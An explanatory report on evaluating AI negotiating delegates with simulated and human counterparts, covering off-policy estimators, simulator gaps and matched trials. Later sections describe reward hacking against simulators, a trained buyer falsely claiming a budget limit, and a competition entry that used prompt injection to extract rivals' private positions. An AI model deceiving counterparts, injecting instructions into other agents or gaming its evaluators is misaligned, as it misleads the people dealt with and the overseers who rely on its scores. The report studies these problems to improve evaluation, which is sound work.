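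Most of the price advantage could also disappear if everyone upgraded. Replacing a Haiku seller with Opus raises the price by $2.68, and replacing the Haiku buyer with Opus lowers it by $2.45. If the two effects add up, upgrading both sides raises the price by only $0.23. Participants in an all-Opus market might still find more deals or better matches.

An owner considering a better delegate therefore needs reruns that change only their own agent, while an organiser choosing a model for everyone needs reruns that change every agent. Project Deal's mixed runs fall between these cases because about half the agents used each model.

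Both sides of every deal also used Claude models, which may share bargaining habits. When two Opus agents negotiated over the bike, the seller asked for $75, the buyer suggested meeting in the middle at $55, and the seller proposed splitting the difference at $65, which the buyer accepted at once. Another company's model, or a person, might have held out. The $2.68 and $2.45 are therefore estimates for markets made up of these two Claude models.

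### Using old transcripts without a simulator

A business with many recorded negotiations can evaluate a new delegate without simulating anyone. Off-policy evaluation gives more weight to transcripts that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The estimated value of the new policy is:

V(new) ≈ (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × uᵢ

wᵢ = the product, over all turns t in transcript i, of π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

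n is the number of transcripts, and uᵢ is the surplus in transcript i. The fraction compares how likely each policy was to take the recorded action a_t in state s_t. The probabilities of the seller's replies cancel out of the formula because a given seller responds to the same history in the same way whichever policy produced it. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a model of the seller.

Suppose an old delegate made one final offer in each of 100 negotiations, choosing $850 half the time and $900 half the time. The $850 offer succeeded in 20 of 50 cases and earned $150 each time. The $900 offer succeeded in 40 of 50 and earned $100. The old policy's average is therefore $70. A new policy would offer $850 in 80% of cases, so those transcripts get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the others get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4:

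V(new) ≈ (1.6 × 20 × $150 + 0.4 × 40 × $100) / 100 = $64

The method becomes much less precise in longer negotiations because the per-turn weights multiply. If the new policy was 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of ten turns, the transcript gets a weight of about 58. If it was half as likely each time, the weight is about 0.001.

A few transcripts can then dominate the estimate. Suppose the old policy is equally likely to hold firm or concede at each of ten turns, while the new one holds firm 75% of the time. On average, about 5% of the old transcripts have at least eight firm moves, and these carry 53% of the total weight. A hundred old transcripts are about as informative as 11 from the new policy. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of such estimates can easily grow exponentially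 with the number of steps.

Jiang and Li describe a version that calculates a separate weight for each step's reward. This usually helps, but it makes no difference in a negotiation where the only reward is the surplus at the end. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of transcripts reduces variance but introduces some bias. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) describes capping the weights. A cap stops one transcript from dominating, but it also reduces the influence of the transcripts most typical of the new policy.

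The ratios become useless if an action is a whole message, because two models will almost never write the same one. The evaluator can instead treat only the price as the action and estimate its probability by having each delegate respond to the saved state many times. But this assumes that the wording didn't influence the seller. It also requires access to the old delegate, which may no longer be available or may have been a person.

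*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* uses a method that doesn't need the old policy's probabilities. It directly estimates how much more often each combination of state and action would occur under the new policy than in the records. It still can't give an accurate estimate when these ratios are large, which happens when the records contain few moves like the new policy's.

*Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses both off-policy evaluation and ratings from people who talked to the system. It describes off-policy evaluation as often easier and especially useful early in development, but less reliable.

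### Correcting a simulator with real transcripts

The *doubly robust* estimator combines a model's predictions with evidence from real transcripts. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences. For the state at turn t, their estimate is:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + V_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions of the state and action values under the new policy, ρ_t is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at turn t, and r_t is any reward at that turn. V_{t+1} is the same estimate for the rest of the negotiation, and the calculation works backwards from the end. The last part of the formula measures how far the recorded result differed from the prediction. (This version doesn't discount later rewards.)

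In the example with one final offer, suppose a simulator predicts an average surplus of $70 from offering $850 and $75 from offering $900. For the new policy, it predicts:

0.8 × $70 + 0.2 × $75 = $71

The real transcripts averaged $60 and $80 for these offers, so the simulator was $10 too high for one and $5 too low for the other. The average correction is:

0.5 × 1.6 × (−$10) + 0.5 × 0.4 × $5 = −$7

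The corrected estimate is $64, the same as before. If the ratios are correct, the method gives the right answer on average even with a poor simulator, and a good simulator reduces the variance. Jiang and Li explain that the correction removes uncertainty about which actions the old policy happened to take, but not about how the other side responded. In this example, the variance falls by only about 12%, from 8,064 to 7,121, because most of it comes from whether the seller accepted.

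The transcripts used for the correction must not also be used to build the simulator or choose the new policy, because their errors would then not be independent of the predictions. An evaluator with 1,000 recorded negotiations could use half to build the simulator and the other half for the correction. The workshop owner, with one recorded purchase, has too little data for either.

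## How closely simulated counterparts match people

If an evaluator has no real transcripts for correcting a simulator, the simulator's errors directly affect the policy's score. The *simulator gap* is the difference between a policy's result against the simulator and its result against the people the simulator represents. A simulated seller can sound like a real person and still have a large gap.

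### Building a human-like seller

The usual method is role-play, in which the evaluator gives a general-purpose language model written instructions saying who it is playing, what it is selling, the lowest price it may accept and sometimes how it should behave. Unlike the scripted seller in TERMS-Bench, this seller can respond to arguments, such as a complaint about rust. The evaluator still knows the seller's lowest price, but no formula determines how it concedes, so no one can calculate the best policy against it.

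The alternative is to train a model on records of people negotiating so that it predicts what a person would do or say next. A trained model can pick up habits that no one thought to put in the instructions, but its training records provide little evidence of how a person would respond to an offer from the delegate that is unlike any in those records.

*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to estimate what people would pay for household products and computers. Further training on earlier human surveys made the model's estimates more accurate, even for new product features, but Brand and colleagues found no similar improvement for new kinds of product or for differences between groups of customers. By analogy, a simulator trained on sales of used lathes might represent a lathe seller well and a van seller badly.

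Training a model to imitate people can also make it a worse substitute for them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour, and all four resembled real customers less than the best general-purpose models did. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The researchers think these models are poor at following complicated role-play instructions, so a more capable model trained on negotiations might do better.

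### What a comparison of policies requires

A simulated seller may sound human, or it may accept offers, refuse them and concede at rates similar to people's. Testing against it may also rank policies correctly, meaning that the delegate that earns more against the simulator also earns more against people. An owner choosing between two delegates needs only the correct ranking.

Suppose every simulated seller in the machine example settles for $20 less than the real seller it stands for. The firm policy closes 57% of its negotiations, so its simulated score is $11.40 too high. The soft policy closes 89%, so its score is $17.80 too high. The firm policy's lead shrinks from $18.80 to $12.40, but the owner still makes the right choice.

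Now suppose the prices are right but the simulated patient sellers are too agreeable. They accept the firm policy's terms 50% of the time, while real ones would accept only 30% of the time. The firm policy would really earn:

0.6 × 0.3 × $200 + $108 = $144

That is less than the soft policy's $149.20, so the owner would choose the wrong delegate. Agreeable simulators are likely to favour firm policies. The soft policy already closes 95% of its negotiations with patient sellers, so a more agreeable seller can hardly raise its score.

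A correct ranking isn't enough for an owner who wants to know how many dollars a delegate will earn, because the $20 error makes both scores too high. Whether a counterpart sounds human matters only if its wording changes what the delegate does. It did in TERMS-Bench, where models earned less from counterparts with informative language.

### People in the simulator's place

Two studies from early 2026 replaced simulated customers with people in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. A language model normally plays the customer. The agent looks up orders or bookings in a database and changes them as company policy allows.

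Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The researchers combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern the customer's behaviour: communication style, how quickly they give information, how they express doubt or ask for clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. For each measured habit, the similarity score is:

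100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the model's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The fifth comparison is between the model's ratings of the agent and people's ratings. The sixth is a calibration error, which measures whether the agent succeeds on the same kinds of task with simulated customers as with people:

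calibration error = Σ (N_b / N) × |S_b − H_b|

Here b is one of five groups of tasks, sorted by difficulty, N_b is the number of tasks in that group, and N is the total number of tasks. S_b and H_b are the agent's success rates on those tasks with the simulator and with people. The measure can detect errors that cancel out in the overall average. If the simulated success rate is 20 points too high on half the tasks and 20 points too low on the rest, the averages match but the calibration error is 0.20.

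The table shows some of the results. Its first row compares the three groups of people with one another, so it indicates how much disagreement to expect even from a perfect simulator.

| Customer played by | Communication style | Overall index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 92.7 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 73.5 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 71.2 | 0.096 |
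| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 62.1 | 0.339 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 60.3 | 0.081 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, but it was still far below the human score. Newer models weren't reliably closer to people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

The models simulating people were too cooperative. People wrote turns of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed just a name and a postcode, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. People also complained when the agent made mistakes, while the models tended to suggest politely that it try something else. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks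 with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

The overall index can mislead evaluators who are comparing policies, because most of it concerns how the customer talks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the least human styles and a low index, yet its calibration error was as small as the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a much higher index but twice the calibration error. An evaluator who chose a simulator by its index would have rejected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which best reproduced the agent's results.

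Better instructions did not easily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but its share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

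### Errors that differ between groups of people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first checked how much an agent's score depends on the model playing the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A nine-point gap could easily exceed the difference between two agents, so scores from different simulators aren't comparable.

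They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. To choose these, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and took three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0% to 100%. Their calibration measure, reported in percentage points, is similar to the one above, but it uses these six success rates as the difficulty groups and weights each group by its share of the conversations with people.

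The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, close to the simulated average of 50%. But the calibration error was 15.1 points; the averages were close because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks with a simulated success rate of 60% succeeded 39.0% of the time.

Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, and Seshadri and colleagues would then have put the task in the 0% group. The task would seem to have become easier when the agent was tested with any new customers. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tasks by the agent's average success across all the simulators.

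This kind of luck is less likely to explain the differences between groups of people, because everyone's tasks came from the same 18. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, with a calibration error of 11.7 points, and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an error of 20.3 points. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans.

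Changing the simulator's instructions made it more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. When Seshadri and colleagues instructed it to be less polite, its error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city cut the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans. The workshop owner's simulator may therefore be much less accurate for other sellers than for the group it was checked against.

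Neither study tested whether simulators rank agents correctly, because the people in each study dealt with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues tried a second agent with five of the simulators, and their index scores stayed in much the same order. This is evidence about which simulators are most human-like, but it doesn't show which agent people would do better with.

Both studies also concern customer service, where the two sides' interests conflict less than in bargaining. A customer who volunteers every detail usually gets the refund sooner, whereas a seller who volunteers the lowest price they would take loses money. The finding that simulators are too cooperative is therefore a reason to suspect that simulated sellers are too, but the size of the effect can't be applied to prices.

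### Evidence from bargaining

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people and language models more directly. In the study, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or refused. Players could not send messages. Each person played two games and received whatever they gained in one of them. The researchers then gave groups of language models the same starting positions.

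In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total surplus, GPT-4o achieved 62%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42%. Judged by total surplus alone, GPT-4o would look like a good substitute for people.

The language models made quite different offers from people. People usually proposed swapping similar numbers of chips in trades that would benefit themselves. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, occasionally five for one, and many of their proposals would have gained them little or even lost them money. Other models readily accepted these proposals, while people refused one another's more often.

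Total surplus is an even weaker test when price is the only issue, because every deal in the bargaining zone has the same total. A simulator that closed deals as often as people do would match their total surplus even if it conceded most of that surplus to the other side.

The chip game tested only two models, both from 2024. Models traded only with models, so the results don't show how GPT-4o would have answered a person's offer. Qian and colleagues also suggest that people might bargain harder once they realise the model concedes easily.

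In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students who had just taken a negotiation course tried to sell a property to GPT-5 in up to six rounds of free conversation. In the 68 sessions of the main analysis, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students 39.7%. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms, the students took 53.8%, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

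The researchers also compared pairs of students with pairs of models negotiating another job offer, in which better trade-offs between the terms create more value for both sides. The student pairs created 87.4% of the possible value, the GPT-5 pairs 96.0%, and the GPT-4.1 pairs 80.5%.

GPT-4o was more generous than people in one setting, and GPT-5 took more than people did in another. Some of this contrast may come from differences between the games. But in the five-model tournament, where the game was the same throughout, o3 as a buyer still earned far more from DeepSeek sellers than from copies of itself. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the gap between simulated and human counterparts by assuming that simulated sellers always concede too much.

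The instructions may also contribute to the gap. In both studies, the models negotiated for themselves and were not told to imitate a typical person. A capable model told to get a good price for a used machine may well outdo the person actually selling it.

### Prices that simulated people would accept

Research on simulated shoppers gives evaluators reasons not to let the language model choose the seller's limit too. *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger in the *Journal of Marketing Analytics*. They asked people for the most they would pay for each of four products. A randomly drawn price could then determine whether the person bought the item, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. OpenAI models answered for simulated shoppers with matching characteristics.

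The simulated shoppers' average was about 86% too high for a chocolate product, about 3% too high for a glass bottle and too low for earplugs. Some of the models' prompts included a price range that people hadn't seen. Removing it changed the estimates substantially but didn't consistently improve them. The researchers used different model versions for different products, so they can't attribute the different results to the products alone.

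Even for the glass bottle, the answers had a different spread and led to different pricing results. The same thing can happen with sellers. Suppose a delegate makes one final offer, and sellers accept anything at or above their limit. In one population, every seller has a limit of $800. In the other, half have a limit of $600 and half $1,000, so the average is also $800. These are the owner's average surpluses:

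| Final offer | All limits $800 | Half $600, half $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $820 | $180 | $90 |
| $620 | $0 | $190 |

The better policy in one population is the worse one in the other, although a check of the average limit would find no difference.

Language models asked directly for numbers tend to give typical answers, which vary far less than people's answers do, according to *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025). The paper reports better results from a different way of eliciting the answers. In the machine example, the typical seller is patient. If every simulated seller were patient, the soft policy would beat the firm one, $152 to $100, and the test would never include the urgent sellers from whom the firm policy earns most. An evaluator can avoid this by setting each seller's limit and deadline directly, as in the earlier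 examples, and leaving only the bargaining to the model.

### How close is close enough

There is a mathematical limit on how wrong a simulated score can be. Let P_sim(x) be the probability of outcome x in simulation and P_real(x) its probability with people. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is:

d = ½ × Σ |P_sim(x) − P_real(x)|

This is the smallest share of negotiations whose results would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If d is 0.1, changing 10% of the results is enough. Each change can move a result by no more than the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes, so:

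|V_sim − V_real| ≤ (u_max − u_min) × d

In the machine example, results run from a loss of $100 to a surplus of $400, a range of $500. The firm policy leads by $18.80 in simulation. In the worst case, the simulator overrates the firm policy and underrates the soft one, so the lead is safe only if:

$500 × (d_firm + d_soft) < $18.80

If the two distances are equal, each must be below about 0.019, meaning that fewer than two negotiations in a hundred could end differently with real sellers. Using each policy's own range of results ($400 for the firm policy and $300 for the soft one) raises the limit only to about 0.027.

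Confirming such a small distance would take a lot of human data. Even if the simulator were perfect, comparing its known probabilities with the results of 860 real negotiations by the firm policy would show an average distance of about 0.019 by chance alone. Directly comparing the policies in 700 real negotiations each would give an 80% chance of detecting the $18.80 difference. An evaluator with enough data to confirm the simulator's accuracy this way would therefore not need the simulator for this comparison.

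The condition is also much stricter than necessary. If every simulated seller settles for $20 too little, every deal differs from the real one, and the distances are 0.57 for the firm policy and 0.89 for the soft one. The ranking is still correct. The bound allows for the worst combination of errors, but real errors often affect both policies in the same direction. The evaluator has to test the policies on people to find out whether they do.

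### A trial with human sellers

A matched trial runs the same policies in the same cases against people and against the simulator. For the used machine, it could work like this:

1. Choose about five policies that differ widely, including the firm and soft ones, and record the simulator's ranking before the trial starts.
2. Recruit people who resemble the sellers the delegate will meet, and record characteristics that might matter, such as dialect and selling experience.
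3. Give each person a machine to sell and a private limit, with some limits above $1,000. Pay people in proportion to their surplus, and create urgency by reducing some people's payment with each round.
4. Assign people to policies at random, with the same mix of limits and deadlines for every policy, and have the delegate open half the negotiations.
5. Run the simulator with the same limits, deadlines, instructions and opening sides.
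6. Compare the two rankings and the simulator gap for each policy. Then compare how often people and simulated sellers accept similar offers, and how much they concede.

Several of these features come from the studies above. Qian and colleagues assigned private values and paid participants their gains, which made their choices matter more than in pure role-play. Zhu and colleagues balanced who spoke first. They cite evidence that trained students negotiate about as well as professionals, but that evidence doesn't cover untrained people selling things from their garage. Participants should also know as much about the delegate as real sellers would, including whether it is an AI, since this may change how they bargain.

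A simulator that ranked policies at random would get the order right half the time with two policies but only once in 120 times with five, so a complete match is more informative with five. Policies with nearly equal scores may swap places through sampling error, so the evaluator should focus on pairs whose difference would matter to the owner.

Fixing the mix of sellers also reduces the number of people needed, from 700 negotiations per policy to 249, because chance can no longer give one policy a larger share of urgent sellers. The 249 is a minimum, because people with the same limit and deadline will vary more than the simulated sellers in the example. A much smaller trial could easily be inconclusive. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the property sale with and without extra software for planning and tracking the other side's preferences. With 34 sessions for each version, the difference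 was not statistically significant.

If the simulator fails, the evaluator can use the trial's conversations to improve it, but needs different people and cases to test the new version. Zhou and colleagues recommend this separation, and also suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

The average payment in the chip study was $12.24 for a half-hour session. At that rate, testing five policies with 249 people each would cost about $15,200. A workshop that buys one machine a year would never recover that cost, but a company that supplies the delegate to thousands of buyers might. The company would still have to repeat the trial after tuning its delegate against the simulator, because the new policy could behave differently from all five that people had faced.

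## Tactics that pay only against the simulator

A developer who tunes a delegate against a simulator usually tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score. That score is nearly always too high, partly because of luck, which new test runs correct for. It can also be too high because the delegate exploits a weakness in the simulator, and new runs against the same simulator won't correct for that.

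### The best of twenty

Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the workshop's delegate, each worth exactly $168 per purchase. After 270 runs of each version, every score has a standard error of about $10. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winning version will seem to earn about $186.70, although it is no better than the rest. With 1,000 versions, the top score would be about $32 too high on average.

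The developer can correct this *selection noise* by running the winner again on seeds that weren't used to choose it. Its new score will average $168. Adding runs to the original comparison is less efficient, because quadrupling the runs only halves the excess. Paired seeds also help, since luck that every version shares can't decide the winner. If the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to about $13.

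### A flaw that new runs confirm

In practice the versions differ, and each one's simulated score is the sum of its real value, its simulator gap and its sampling error. Enough runs remove the sampling error but leave the gap. Suppose the real values and the gaps are independent, each with a standard deviation of $10. The top-scoring of 20 versions will then score about $26.40 above the average version, and on average only half of that lead is real. Rerunning the simulation with fresh seeds will reproduce the full lead.

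The winner in this example is still better than average, but a rare, large flaw in the simulator is more dangerous. Suppose one version in 1,000 uses a trick that adds $100 in simulation and nothing with real sellers. A developer who tries 20 versions has a 2% chance of including one that uses the trick, while a developer who tries 5,000 has a 99% chance, and that version will probably win. Reinforcement learning can find such a trick sooner because it strengthens rewarded behaviour, so a trick that worked once by accident becomes more frequent. Researchers call exploiting a flaw in this way *reward hacking*.

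### Working out a script's limit

The scripted seller in TERMS-Bench has a weakness of this kind. While the delegate's offer stays the same, the seller moves a fixed fraction of the way from its last price to its limit. With the neutral seller's fraction of 0.26, and ignoring random noise, its prices are $1,200, $1,096 and $1,019. The drops are $104 and $77, and the second is 74% of the first. A delegate that knows the rule can calculate the fraction as 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, and the limit as:

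$1,200 − $104 / 0.26 = $800

The delegate risks nothing by making the two low offers that produce these prices, because the seller can't leave before round 5. From round 3, the delegate can offer $800 every time. The neutral seller almost always accepts $800, its limit, before the rounds run out, so the owner gets the entire $200 bargaining zone.

Noise in the prices makes the calculation less exact, but a delegate trained on thousands of these negotiations could learn to approximate it without seeing the formula. A human seller has no reason to concede in a constant ratio, and might stop replying after the second low offer.

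### Wearing down an agreeable model

A language-model seller may give in too easily, even though it has no formula for a delegate to work out. Studies with human participants have found simulated customers too cooperative. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent in training can exploit a simulator's *sycophancy*, its tendency to agree even with mistakes, and learn to win approval instead of doing the task. A delegate might learn to repeat the same low offer with new pleas until the seller accepts.

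In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) guarded against the crudest version of this problem. They trained a buyer on 802 Amazon products against a seller that used the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The seller sometimes ignored its own cost and agreed to sell below it. The software around the seller intercepted those replies, so the buyer never earned a reward from them. For a completed deal, the buyer's reward was the share of the bargaining zone it kept. It lost a full point for exceeding its budget.

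The buyer first learned to open very low. Between the 12th and 20th rounds of training, the seller refused so often that deals became scarce, and the buyer then raised its opening offers slightly. After the 30th round, it lowered them again, but this time about 90% of possible deals went through and the conversations grew longer. Liu and colleagues interpret this last phase as persuasion. In one of their examples, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70. It opened at $10, rose to $25 and then $30, falsely claimed it could go no higher, and bought the product for $30.

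The safeguard stops the seller from selling below its cost, but not from conceding too easily at prices above it. A person who listed something at $70 might not answer an offer of $10. The training results can't show whether the buyer learned to persuade or just learned to wear down one particular model.

### The MIT competition

Some messages work on language models for reasons that don't apply to people. The best-documented case comes from the February 2025 MIT competition, in which Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*) asked entrants to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.20, so the agents differed only in their instructions. The first version of the paper covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations, and the later version covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

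Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp. The organisers then tested their agents on the sale of a used table, which entrants had not seen, to show them the difference between instructions that suit one case and those that work more widely. Entrants revised their instructions and submitted agents for a round-robin with three negotiations: the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The score combined how much an agent claimed for itself, how much value the two sides created together, how the other side felt about the negotiation, and how few turns it took.

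The organisers also tried to limit selection noise by resampling results from the preliminary round to simulate 1,000 competitions at each of several sizes. They found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent usually produced the same winner at least 95% of the time, and chose 200. That makes the ranking repeatable against these opponents, though it might change against others.

GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers also measured dominance. Warm agents reached more deals in all three negotiations, and in the two with several issues they also earned more points and created more joint value. Among completed deals, however, warm agents claimed less and dominant ones claimed more. The firm and soft policies in the machine example show a similar trade-off between reaching a deal and getting a good price.

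MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. Opponents often walked away from an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics, so it also had trouble claiming value. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

As in Project Deal, people chose their own instructions, so these results don't prove that warmth caused the better outcomes. An evaluator could test this by changing only the tone of each entry and rerunning it.

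One of the entries that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, sending text that the other model mistakes for an instruction. It made rivals disclose their private bargaining positions this way, then challenged any offer worse than what they had disclosed. It ranked in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction with the negotiation, which hurt its overall score. The overall winner, "NegoMate", instead reasoned through its goals, limits and likely trade-offs before each negotiation.

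Walsh notes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the disclosure tactic wouldn't work the same way on people, who would probably see that the request was inappropriate. Whether its high score is misleading therefore depends on whom the delegate will negotiate with. The gain is real against AI sellers with the same vulnerability, until someone fixes it. A workshop that buys from people would gain nothing, and even with AI sellers, the owner may not want to get a price this way.

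The competition also had a section with human counterparts. By the paper's first version, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking needs at least 100 negotiations per agent, so this was enough to rank only about 15 agents. People's ratings of how a negotiation felt correlated at 0.54 with those of AI agents. AI counterparts can therefore give a rough idea of the impression an agent makes on people, but the correlation is not evidence about the prices people would accept.

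### Negotiators trained against models

This problem predates large language models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis et al. (2017) trained a negotiator to imitate human conversations about dividing a set of objects, then used reinforcement learning to improve its results against another model. When both models kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language, because each needed only the other to respond well and the reward didn't require a person to understand them. The researchers prevented most of the drift by freezing one model and training the other on human conversations alongside reinforcement learning.

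Strategies can drift even when agents don't use language. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players depend on one another's support. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version where players can't send messages, entirely by having them play copies of themselves. The agents did poorly when placed among agents that played like people. With seven players, a good move depends on what the others expect, and the copies had developed expectations that human-like players didn't share.

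*LOGIGEN* (2026) shows how such a failure can develop during training. The researchers trained two customer service agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, at a temperature of 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. The agent with the more predictable, low-temperature customer earned higher rewards sooner. Its test score stayed high throughout training when DeepSeek also played the customer in the test. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned lower rewards in training but kept its performance with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent.

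The researchers think the first agent had learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. Someone who had tested it only with that model would not have noticed the problem. The researchers recommend simulators built on several models, with varied personalities and less predictable behaviour.

Blocking individual tricks may not be enough. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained models to write realistic conversation and used a small language model to grade them. The models learned to raise their scores with very long replies, needless questions and several alternative answers in brackets. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks, but new ones appeared. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training.

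Training against a better simulator can make a policy more widely useful. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user trained on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with this relatively small model outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when both were tested with nine new user models. This held for all nine. The paper proposes judging a simulator by how closely it matches people and how well policies trained against it perform with other users. The second measure relates more directly to exploitation, although the nine new users in this test were also models.

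### Simulated gains and live gains

In their study of language-based economic games, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a policy does better when it has a description of its opponent's behaviour. They ran the test in simulation and in live play against AI agents on a competition platform. The table shows the estimated gain from the description.

| Game | Gain in simulation | Gain in live play | 95% interval for live gain | Live games with / without description |
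|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | −0.09 | +2.52 | −13.11 to 18.61 | 17 / 21 |
| Negotiation | +0.23 | +1.90 | −8.38 to 12.23 | 50 / 50 |
| Persuasion | about 0 | −1.51 | −12.98 to 10.20 | 46 / 34 |

The simulation measures payoffs and the platform measures percentiles, so only the signs of the gains can be compared, not their sizes. In bargaining, the simulation shows a statistically clear loss, with an interval from −0.14 to −0.04, while the live games show a gain of 2.52. But the simulation used 18,000 test cases and the live comparison only 38 games, too few for the table to show whether the simulator was right. If live results kept the same spread, it would take at least 1,500 suitable games for the interval around the live gain to exclude zero. Only about one live bargaining game in nine was suitable, because the opponent had to show a particular style of play, so reaching that number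 would have taken more than 13,000 games.

The persuasion results had a different problem, which was that a change of strategy didn't always reach the live opponent. In simulation, the description changed the chosen strategy in 64% of cases, but in live play the software that turned strategies into messages could produce the same generic message for different strategies. In a second live test, the description could alter the message or purchase directly. The estimated gain rose to 5.91 points over the first 334 games, although the interval still included zero. Evaluators who compare simulated and live results need to check that the same policy is running in both.

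### Simulators that favour the delegate on purpose

A simulator can also be designed to respond too favourably to the agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that negotiates with the same opponent repeatedly. Before each move, the agent lists five possible moves, simulates the rest of the negotiation for each one against a model of the opponent, and chooses the move with the best result. The opponent model learns from earlier negotiations, but where the opponent's response is uncertain, it is prompted to predict one that favours the agent.

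This optimism encourages the delegate to try untested offers. Suppose it knows that a final offer of $900, which would gain the owner $100, has a 70% chance of success and so is worth $70 on average. It has never tried $700, which would gain the owner $300 but really has only a 10% chance, making it worth $30. An optimistic simulator might put that chance at 50%, so the offer seems to be worth $150. The delegate tries it, probably fails, and has a refusal on record before the next negotiation. The experiment costs the owner $40 on average, but such experiments sometimes reveal a better offer.

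In a one-off evaluation, no later negotiation corrects the guess, so the evaluator would report $150. The error would be largest for the moves with the least evidence. A simulator built to help a delegate plan is therefore unsuitable for scoring that delegate unless the evaluator removes the optimism.

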